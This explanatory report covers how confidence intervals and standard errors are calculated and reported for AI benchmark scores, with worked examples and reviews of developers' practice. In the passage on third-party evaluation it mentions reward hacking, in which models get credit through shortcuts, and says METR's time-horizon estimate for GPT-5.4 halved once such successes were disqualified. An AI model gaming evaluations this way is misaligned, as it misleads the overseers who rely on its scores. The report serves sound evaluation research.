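# Error bars in AI model evaluations since 2024: who reports confidence intervals, how they are calculated and how to check them

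## What an error bar on a benchmark score means, and how rare it was before late 2024

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct answers. Developers and independent testers give the set to an AI model, mark its answers and publish the share it got right, such as 81.2%. This score is a point estimate, a single number with no statement of its uncertainty. An error bar is any range around that number that shows how far off it might be. Researchers in many other sciences routinely report error bars, but the practice began to spread in AI evaluation only in late 2024. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey of the available statistical methods, still describes its adoption as uneven.

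### Why a second measurement would give a different score

Most benchmark scores are averages of ones and zeros. A program gives the model each question, compares the answer with the key, and records a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. One complete attempt at a question is called a trial, so running the benchmark once gives one trial per question.

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be on the test. The people who wrote a chemistry test could have written other questions of the same kind and difficulty, and a model with patchy knowledge would have done somewhat better or worse on those. The score also varies because a language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds some less obvious causes: hardware that does not repeat a calculation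 exactly, randomness in the environment where the model works, and the evaluation procedure itself.

To separate these effects, imagine that the model answered every question thousands of times. Each question would then have its own expected score, close to 100% for a question the model knows well and 50% for one it gets right half the time. Between-question variance is the variation in expected scores between questions. Within-question variance is the variation across repeated trials of the same question. It is largest where the expected score is 50% and zero where the model is always right or always wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls between-question variance "data noise" and within-question variance "prediction noise", and explains how they differ in practice. A tester can measure prediction noise directly by running the benchmark again. Rerunning the same questions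 cannot directly measure the uncertainty due to the choice of questions, or reduce it.

### A worked example: 80% on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a standard test for the most capable models. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 198 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so guessing scores 25% on average. Its makers picked the questions from a pool of 448 because two independent experts had answered them correctly and most skilled non-experts had not.

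Take a model that gets 80% of the questions right, about 158 of them. The standard error is the typical amount by which that score would vary if the tester repeated the evaluation on a new sample. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it depends only on the score p and the number of questions n:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The product p(1 − p) is the variance of a single one-or-zero result, and averaging n independent results divides it by n. The standard error is the square root of that variance, so halving it takes four times as many questions, in this case 792.

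A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. In large samples, it is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors (more precisely, 1.96). For the model at 80%, that means 5.6 points either side, or 74.4% to 85.6%. A rival's score of 77% or 83% would fall well inside this range, but testing whether the two models really differ requires an interval on the difference between their scores.

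An unlabelled error bar is ambiguous, since "80 ± 2.8" and "80 ± 5.6" can describe the same result, with the first showing one standard error and the second showing two. The research group Epoch AI, for instance, uses error bars of one standard error on its main benchmark charts. A reader who mistakes these for 95% intervals will think the scores are about twice as precise as they are.

The width also depends on the score. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent ranking, places GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3%. At that level, the formula for a single run gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval of about 2.6 points either side. The third-place model scores 95.3%, a gap equivalent to two questions.

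### Why five trials shrink only part of the error

Many testers run each question several times and average the results. This helps less than one might expect, because it reduces only the variance within questions. Suppose the model at 80% always gets 70% of the questions right, never gets 10% right, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20%. The variance of a single result is 0.16, of which 0.11 is between questions and 0.05 is within them. Averaging five trials divides only the 0.05 by five, which lowers the total to 0.12 and the standard error from 2.8 points to 2.5. Even a thousand trials would lower the standard error only to 2.4, and more would barely change it.

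Repeated trials reduce the standard error more when a model's answers vary more between trials. If a model scored the same 80% by always answering 60% of the questions correctly and answering the other 40% correctly half the time, five trials would cut the standard error to 2.0 points.

Five answers to the same question are closely related, so treating five trials of 198 questions as 990 independent answers gives the wrong standard error, 1.3 points. The spread between runs is only part of the error. In the first example above, the scores of complete runs would typically fall about 1.6 points from their long-run average, but that figure doesn't include the error from the choice of questions.

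Epoch AI ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reported a mean of 0.55 ± 0.03. The formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points for a single run at 55%, so averaging 16 runs seems to have reduced the error only slightly, though the exact reduction is unclear because the reported figure is rounded.

Anthropic had claimed 65% for the same model. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings, and says testers often do not report their prompt or their temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. An error bar calculated from questions and trials does not account for such differences.

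### What developers printed in 2023 and 2024

The reports on GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3, three of the main models of the period, give only point estimates in their main benchmark tables.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model with earlier systems on seven academic benchmarks, with scores given to one decimal place. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, GPT-4 scored 67.0%. The formula gives a 95% interval of 7.2 points either side, a range that the score alone does not show.

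OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on many human exams. For the multiple-choice sections, it generally refined its method on one exam, then ran a second, held-out exam once for the final score. Many entries in the exam table give a range, such as "85th - 100th" percentile for AP Biology. This range reflects how many human candidates share the same grade, not how much GPT-4's own result might vary.

OpenAI reported GPT-4's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, as 392, without an error bar, although it had the data to calculate one. The rating was the average from ten contests, each simulated 100 times. According to the appendix, GPT-4 solved no problems in roughly half of the simulations, while its best single contest gave a rating of about 1300.

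Google's *Gemini* (2023) reported the best results to date on 30 of 32 benchmarks. One of these was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% and human experts scored 89.8%. Google called it the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, but reported no error bar with the 0.24-point lead. On 150 questions from American mathematics competitions, Gemini Ultra solved 48 (32%) and GPT-4 solved 45 (30%). Each of these two scores has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

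Yet Google included confidence intervals in the same report, in a table on factual accuracy. Human annotators checked Gemini Pro's answers, and the share with factual errors fell from 6.7% (95% interval 5.8% to 7.8%) to 3.8% (3.1% to 4.8%) after further training. A neighbouring column, for an automatically scored test, has no intervals. It therefore seems unlikely that Google left intervals out of its benchmark tables because it lacked the statistical knowledge.

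*The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's model card of March 2024, says more about noise, but only in its text. Anthropic found "very high variance" on GPQA when the model reasoned step by step before answering, so it averaged ten runs on the Diamond set and shuffled the answer options each time. It also tried majority voting, in which the model answers each question 32 times and the most frequent answer counts. Even with majority voting, some runs scored in the low 60s and others in the mid-to-high 50s on the same questions. The results table gives 50.4% without majority voting and 59.5% with it, but no range for either score.

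The exception was Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024. Meta described benchmark scores as estimates of a model's true performance, because a benchmark is a finite sample from some wider distribution, and gave 95% confidence intervals based on the same formula as above. It also gave intervals for competitors' models, including 67.0 ± 7.2 for GPT-4 on HumanEval and 74.4 ± 6.7 for Gemini Ultra. Google had shown that 7.4-point lead in bold. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 7.4 ± 9.8 points, so the data are compatible with no lead. A question-by-question comparison might have shown whether Gemini Ultra was really ahead, but it requires each model's individual answers.

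Meta acknowledged that its formula assumes scores follow a normal distribution, which cannot be exactly true of scores limited to between 0 and 100%. Its early experiments with the bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on data resampled with replacement, suggested that the approximation was good for right-or-wrong scoring. Meta gave no intervals for scores that are not simple averages. It also called its intervals a lower bound on the real variation, because the sampling of questions is only one source of variation.

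Some of the entries show the formula's limits. The smallest Llama 3 model scored 57.1 ± 25.9 on the AP Physics exam, and the largest scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on AP Biology. The formula gives ± 0.0 for any perfect score, however short the exam, so the zero does not mean the result is certain.

Even Meta, which did report confidence intervals for Llama 3, left them out of its headline table. That table gives HumanEval scores of 89.0% for the largest Llama 3 model, 90.2% for GPT-4o and 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the highest score in bold. The intervals for these scores, between 4.2 and 4.8 points either side, appear only in a detailed table much later in the paper. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (November 2024), Miller still found error bars "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer evaluations. He named Llama 3 as a notable exception, but judged some of its intervals too narrow and others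 too wide.

### A count of academic papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed 445 academic papers that introduced or substantially modified a language model benchmark. Only 16.0% of them, about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results.

The reviewers began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences in machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" and found 2,189 matches. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts made the final selection. Most of the matches came from the later years, with only 14 from 2018 and 2019, so the 16% mainly reflects practice shortly before the end of 2024.

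The figure is approximate because only one reviewer coded each paper. When a second reviewer recoded 46 of them, agreement across all the questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Misclassification could move the share by some percentage points in either direction, but hardly enough to mean that error bars were common. The standard was also lenient, since any kind of uncertainty estimate counted.

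The standard formula for a confidence interval treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a wider pool. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the papers they reviewed used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be easy to get. An interval on such a benchmark can be calculated correctly even when it is unclear what wider set of questions it refers to.

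Some benchmark makers had reported uncertainty for years. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a 2021 set of grade-school mathematics problems, as their worked example, and note that its makers compared models over multiple runs and gave standard deviations. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting the sample size, justifying the statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) and giving an uncertainty estimate for every primary score. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* makes a similar complaint about evaluations in general, and reanalyses a recent paper to show what basic statistics would add.

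The 16% covers peer-reviewed academic papers. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses benchmarks that industry labs release without formal peer review. The search also leaves out the reports in which developers publish a new model's scores on existing benchmarks, so the figure does not measure developers' practice.

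## Anthropic's 2024 guidance on calculating error bars

Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Adding Error Bars to Evals* on 4 November 2024 as a practical guide for people who run evaluations and have some training in statistics. The guide adapts formulas that are mostly standard in other sciences to language models. It presents them as a procedure, from calculating the error of a single score to working out how many questions a new benchmark needs. Two weeks later, Anthropic published *A statistical approach to model evaluations*, which summarizes the guide in plain language as five recommendations.

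### Treating the questions as a sample

The procedure assumes that the n questions in a benchmark are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. The published score is an estimate of μ, the model's average score over that whole population. If the assumption holds, conclusions from one benchmark should also apply to a new benchmark with equally difficult questions.

Miller writes the model's score on question i as

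s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the expected score on that question and ε_i is the random part, which averages zero. The between-question variance is Var(x). The within-question variance is E[σ_i²], the average over all questions of σ_i², the variance of ε_i.

### The standard error of a single score

The benchmark score s̄ is the average of the n question scores. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal distribution, even if the individual scores don't. Its standard error is

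SE = √( V / n ), with V = Σ(s_i − s̄)² / (n − 1)

V is the sample variance of the question scores. To calculate it, the tester subtracts the average from each score, squares the differences, adds them up and divides by n − 1. The 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE. When every score is 0 or 1, V is almost exactly p(1 − p), which gives the shorter formula used above for GPQA Diamond.

The shorter formula fails when answers can earn partial credit. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half. Its average is 0.7, so p(1 − p) is 0.21, but the variance of the scores is only 0.01. The shorter formula would make the standard error more than four times as large as it should be. Miller judged some intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report too wide because the report used the shorter formula even for F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the key.

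Evan Miller, who wrote the guidance, considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, although it was common practice and OpenAI's open-source Evals software used it. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using the central limit theorem on small benchmarks because they find that it gives inadequate estimates of uncertainty there.

Miller suggests a table that gives the number of questions and puts the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, such as 65.5% (0.7%). *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends confidence intervals for charts, where developers who draw error bars nearly always use standard errors. The choice matters little in a clearly labelled table, because a reader can convert between the two by multiplying or dividing by 1.96.

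### Clustering related questions

Many benchmarks break the assumption that questions are independent. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. Twelve such questions contain less information than twelve questions about different passages, so the ordinary formula gives a standard error that is too small.

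The remedy is a clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. With s_i,c as the score on question i in cluster c, the formula is

SE_clustered = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_i,c − s̄) ]² )

The tester subtracts the overall average from each question's score and adds up the results within each cluster. The tester then squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by n.

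If a model that averages 75% gets all four questions about a passage right, each score is 0.25 above average. The cluster's total is 1, so the passage adds 1 to the sum of squares, whereas four unrelated questions with the same scores would add only 0.25 (4 × 0.25²). If the model gets three right and one wrong, the total is zero and the passage adds nothing, whereas unrelated questions would add 0.75. The clustered standard error is therefore larger than the ordinary one when a model tends to get whole passages right or wrong. The two are about the same if the questions in each cluster are no more alike than any others.

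Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three real benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 grade-school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below shows how many unrelated questions would be equally informative, calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Equivalent unrelated questions |
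|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

Accounting for clustering widens the 95% interval on DROP from 0.9 points either side to 2.6. RACE-H, the other reading test, is then far more precise than DROP with about a third as many questions, though the two look equally precise when clustering is ignored. Readers can't tell this from the score and the number of questions, so Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters too. Meta's Llama 3 report ignored clustering, and he concludes that its intervals for reading comprehension are probably too narrow.

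Anthropic advises testers to cluster standard errors by whatever unit the benchmark's makers drew independently, such as the passage. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), clusters them only if users select that option, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*.

### Reducing the noise within questions

If the model answers every question K times, the variance of its average score is

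Var(s̄) = ( Var(x) + E[σ_i²] / K ) / n

Only the second term shrinks as K grows, so Miller advises raising K until E[σ_i²]/K is much smaller than Var(x). In his example, the expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ_i²] is 1/6. Compared with one trial per question, two trials cut the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, which would make the standard error 42% smaller. The tester must first average each question's trials, then use those averages as the question scores in the formula.

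A single run can give a misleading score on agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a task in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two agent harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

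Testers can remove the within-question noise completely on some tests. When a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, the tester can read the probability it assigns to each option. If the correct answer is B and the model gives B a probability of 0.7, the question's score is 0.7 instead of a random 0 or 1. A single pass then gives the same score as the average of infinitely many trials. The method doesn't work if the model reasons step by step first, because the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. In November 2024 Anthropic knew of no open-source framework that implemented the method.

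Miller advises against reducing variance by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next word, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In one example, the expected scores on true-or-false questions are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always answers questions with an expected score above 0.5 correctly and all others incorrectly. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance, which repeating the questions cannot reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. In his second example, where expected scores lie between 1/3 and 1, the change also raises the average score from 67% to 75%, so the tester is no longer measuring the same thing.

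Measurements on real models agree with the first example. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, by Sida Wang of Meta, compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at two temperatures. Most of the noise was within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Agents' results can vary between runs even at zero temperature, where Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points.

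### Comparing two models question by question

Readers usually want to know whether one model is better than another. Treating two models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap is common but unreliable, as an invented example shows.

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 500 unrelated questions once. A gets 400 right (80%) and B gets 380 right (76%). A's 95% interval is 76.5% to 83.5% and B's is 72.3% to 79.7%. The intervals overlap by more than three points, so readers would usually consider the models tied.

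The right test puts an interval on the difference. If the tester knows only the two scores, the standard error of the difference is

SE_unpaired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ) = √( 1.79² + 1.91² ) ≈ 2.6 points

The difference is 4 points, with an interval of −1.1 to 9.1. This still includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the formula treats the models as if they had sat different exams, and it ignores the fact that both tend to find the same questions hard. The individual answers contain that information:

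| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 345 | 55 |
| A wrong | 35 | 65 |

For a paired comparison, the tester subtracts B's score from A's on every question and applies the ordinary standard error formula to the 500 differences. Each difference is 0 where the models did equally well, +1 where only A was right and −1 where only B was. With a as the number of questions that only A got right and b as the number that only B got right, this simplifies to

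SE_paired = √( a + b − (a − b)² / n ) / n = √( 90 − 0.8 ) / 500 ≈ 1.9 points

The interval is now 0.3 to 7.7 points. It excludes zero, so A's lead is statistically significant even though the two separate intervals overlap widely.

Two models' scores must be about 7.3 points apart before their separate intervals stop overlapping, but a gap of 5.1 points is statistically significant under the unpaired formula, and 3.7 under the paired one. When models do well on the same questions, intervals that don't overlap therefore indicate a real difference, but a difference can also be real when the intervals overlap.

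The same two scores can also support a different conclusion. If A alone had been right on 85 questions and B alone on 65, the scores would still be 80% and 76%, but the paired interval would be −0.8 to 8.8 percentage points, which includes zero. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the scores alone, so developers have good reason to publish question-level results or the paired interval.

Miller also gives a version of the formula that needs only the two standard errors and ρ, the correlation between the models' question scores:

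SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B )

In the invented example, ρ is 0.48. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks, so pairing usually narrows the error bars considerably, and it requires no extra testing. If the questions come in groups, the tester should apply the clustered formula to the differences.

The guide's example compares two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, with a paired interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points, because the paired intervals on the other two benchmarks include zero. Counting wins would favour Dreadnought, and checking for overlap would miss the significant result, since the models' separate MATH intervals overlap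 slightly. The paired standard error for HumanEval is wrong in the example. Miller gives 2.1 points, but the models' standard errors and correlation imply about 2.6. The HumanEval difference is not significant with either figure.

A reader without question-level results can still roughly estimate the standard error of the difference between two models' scores. Wang compared all pairs of models with similar scores on many benchmarks and found that it is usually close to the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For the example above, this gives 1.8 or 1.9 points, almost exactly the paired result. The rule assumes a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation were 0.3 or 0.7, the ends of Anthropic's range, the true standard error would be 18% higher or 23% lower, respectively. The rule underestimates the error for weak models that are close to guessing on multiple-choice tests.

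Repeated trials help much more with a paired difference than with a single score. The same questions are hard for similar models, so pairing removes most of the variance between questions. The remaining variance is mostly within questions, and averaging over repeated trials reduces it. Wang illustrates this with typical pairs of models that score about 50% on HumanEval's 164 questions. An unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 12 points to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

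With enough trials, however, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. In another of Wang's examples, two models have a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly. Many trials would show that the second model is better, but both would score 100% if they answered each question by majority vote over many attempts.

### How many questions a comparison needs

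Testers can use the same quantities to work out in advance whether a benchmark has enough questions for the statistical power they want. For a paired comparison, Miller gives the required number of questions as

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

The symbols are:

- δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, such as 0.03 for three percentage points.
- α is the accepted risk of finding a difference where none exists. For the usual 5%, z_α/2 is 1.96.
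- β is the accepted risk of missing a real difference of size δ. For 20%, which means 80% power, z_β is 0.84.
- ω² is the between-question variance of the difference, Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B), where Cov is the covariance.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' within-question variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per question.

As with the standard error, halving δ takes four times as many questions. The variances have to come from earlier runs with several trials per question.

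In the guide's example, a tester wants to detect a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power. The example assumes no within-question noise, expected scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Miller takes ω², the variance of the difference between the models' expected scores, as 1/9 and gets 969 questions, from which he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 is an arithmetic error. Each model's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and the answer should be 727 questions.

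The advice to have 1,000 questions still holds after the correction, because most evaluations have within-question noise. If the models' answers are scored as either right or wrong and σ_A² and σ_B² are both 1/6, as in the guide's example of repeated trials, the corrected formula requires about 3,630 questions with one trial each, or about 1,020 with ten trials each.

Many popular benchmarks are much smaller. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and Miller calculates that, at this size, running ten trials per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the corrected variance, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8. Unlimited trials would reduce the smallest detectable difference only to 5.7 points, so under these assumptions a benchmark of this size cannot reliably detect a 3-point difference.

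Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a later guide for software teams, seems to contradict this advice. It recommends starting with just 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent often have effects large enough for small samples to detect. It adds that more mature agents may need larger tests. According to the formula, with one trial per task and the same variances as before, 50 tasks can reliably detect a difference of about 26 points, and 20 tasks a difference of about 40. A suite of this size can show that a repair worked, but it is far too small to rank two good models.

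### What OpenAI, Google and Meta have published

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mostly about errors that a confidence interval does not cover. It asks outside testers to state what claim a test supports and to describe the model's tools, agent harness and budget. They should also check for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Its list of details to report includes the number of attempts, but not standard errors or confidence intervals.

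In one of its examples, UK AISI raised the budget in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and performance improved by up to 59%. In another, METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning that it could complete, at a given success rate, tasks that take a skilled person that long. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from reward hacking.

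In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, "noise" means faulty tasks. The company audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and estimated that about 30% were broken, for instance because the tests checked for details missing from the instructions. The best models had reached 80.3%. The standard formula gives a narrow interval of 2.9 points either side of that score, but it doesn't account for the broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

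OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) suggests that companies testing their own AI products review 50 to 100 outputs to identify types of error and how often they occur. It gives no statistical advice. Fifty outputs are enough to identify types of error, since an error that affects 5% of outputs has a 92% chance of appearing at least once. But they give a poor estimate of how often that error occurs, because the standard error would be about 3 percentage points.

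*Who evaluates the evaluations?* (Garg and Pedapudi, Google Cloud, 2026) recommends testing agents on the same question at several levels of vagueness. Garg and Pedapudi's dataset-search agent scored 0.34 on the vaguest wording, 0.76 on the original, and 0.81 and 0.78 on two more specific versions. They infer that there is an ideal level of detail, but they give neither error bars nor the number of questions behind these scores. The drop to 0.34 is large, but the gap between 0.81 and 0.78 could easily be chance.

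Wang's paper from Meta is the closest counterpart to Anthropic's guide and the clearest documented case of its influence. Wang explicitly adopts the guide's approach of calculating the variance directly, credits it with applying the split between the two kinds of variance to language models, and shows that the paired formula agrees closely with two older methods, the bootstrap and the sign test. Wang also criticizes Meta's own practice, arguing that the intervals in the Llama 3 report are too wide for comparing models and add no information, since anyone can calculate them from the score and the number of questions.

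Wang also proposes that benchmark makers measure the noise for all pairs of models and publish it, so that model developers could look up the standard error of a difference instead of calculating it. An outside group could do the same if leaderboards released their question-level results, ideally with several trials per question. The paper leaves out clustering for simplicity, so on benchmarks such as DROP and MGSM, its rule of thumb could make differences between models look more certain than they are.

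## Small benchmarks and what the interval is meant to cover

The basic formula for a 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, is an approximation that needs a large sample. Many difficult benchmarks are small because expert-written tasks are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention MLE-bench, which has 75 machine learning competitions, and AIME, a mathematics exam with 15 problems. The formula is also meant for estimating how a model would do on all questions like those in the benchmark, but some testers only want to know how it does on the benchmark itself.

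### Thirty right out of thirty

If a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly, its score p is 100% and p(1 − p) is zero. The basic formula then gives an interval of zero width, as it did for Llama 3 on AP Biology.

A model with a true score of 95% would get all 30 questions right about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), and the basic formula would then give a zero-width interval that misses the true score. The interval also misses in the rare cases when the model does unusually badly, so this "95%" interval contains the true score only 78% of the time.

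The cause is that the formula estimates the noise from the observed score, so a lucky result near 100% also makes the noise look small. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It considers every possible true score θ and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of p:

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √( θ(1 − θ) / n )

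Solving for θ gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For a perfect score, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). With 30 questions, this is 30/33.84, so the interval runs from 88.6% to 100%. By the same arithmetic, a model that never misbehaves in 30 attempts could have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 11.4%.

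A Bayesian interval gives almost the same answer. It starts from a prior, an assumption made before the test about which true scores are plausible, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all scores from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). For a model that gets 30 out of 30 right, the middle 95% of that distribution, called a credible interval, runs from 88.8% to 99.9%.

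### How far coverage falls below 95%

Nobody knows a real model's true score, so Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of answers at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the basic formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. They missed it more often on smaller benchmarks.

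The bootstrap also did poorly. It resamples the model's answers, so if they are all right, every resample has a perfect score too. Coverage for Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. They are less keen on the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

Critics of Bayesian methods usually object that the choice of prior is arbitrary. To test how much the prior matters, the same researchers simulated models whose true scores all fell in a narrow range, while keeping the prior that treats all scores as equally likely. The intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

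They also calculated intervals for published results on the second 2025 AIME exam and a 20-question test of tool use. Some of the basic formula's error bars had no width, and others extended beyond 100%. For a model that solves 14 of the 15 AIME problems, the basic interval is 80.7% to 106.0%, while the Wilson interval is 70.2% to 98.8%.

A larger comparison supports the recommendation of Wilson intervals. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) introduced evalstats, a free software package that chooses a suitable method for small evaluations. To set its defaults, Arawjo tested the candidate methods in two ways. One set of tests used simulated answers. The other drew small samples from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the full set as the true score. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true score when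 answers were graded as either right or wrong.

| Questions | Basic formula, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Basic formula, real results | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The basic formula does worse on the simulated data because seven of the twelve true scores are at most 10% or at least 90%. In the worst simulated case, its intervals contained the true score only 16.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Wilson intervals. On real results, the basic formula was accurate with 100 questions but not with 30. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 questions.

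### Comparing two models on few questions

Small samples can also make the interval for a paired comparison misleading. Suppose models A and B answer the same 30 questions and disagree on only four, with A right and B wrong each time. A leads by 13.3 points, and the paired formula gives an interval of 1.2 to 25.5 points, which excludes zero. But if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight, so the evidence is much weaker than the interval suggests.

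Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that estimates both models' true scores and the correlation between their answers. Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval, which is simpler. It is calculated by adding two imaginary questions to the data, one that only A got right and one that only B got right, and then applying the paired formula. In the example, the interval becomes −1.9 to 26.9 points, so A's lead is no longer significant.

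In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett-Price interval's coverage never fell below 91.7%, while the Bayesian method's fell to 89.0% in the worst case. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. But the Bonett-Price interval had slightly lower power, detecting 20% of the real differences compared with 24% for the Bayesian method.

In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small benchmarks with clusters of related questions, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate reached the right coverage. A Wilson interval does not correct for clustering, because it treats every answer as independent.

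### When the basic formula is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the basic formula works well on large benchmarks. But they argue that testers have little reason to risk using it, because the alternatives are just as easy to use and perform no worse on large samples. They don't give a minimum number of questions for using the basic formula safely, because that number depends on the data.

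On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the choice of interval matters more for scores near 100%. For a single run with a score of 80%, the basic interval is 74.4% to 85.6% and the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0%, a difference that hardly matters. For the leading score of 96.3%, treated as a single run, the basic interval is 93.7% to 98.9% and the Wilson interval is 92.7% to 98.2%. The upper limit on the error rate is then noticeably higher with the Wilson interval, at 7.3% instead of 6.3%.

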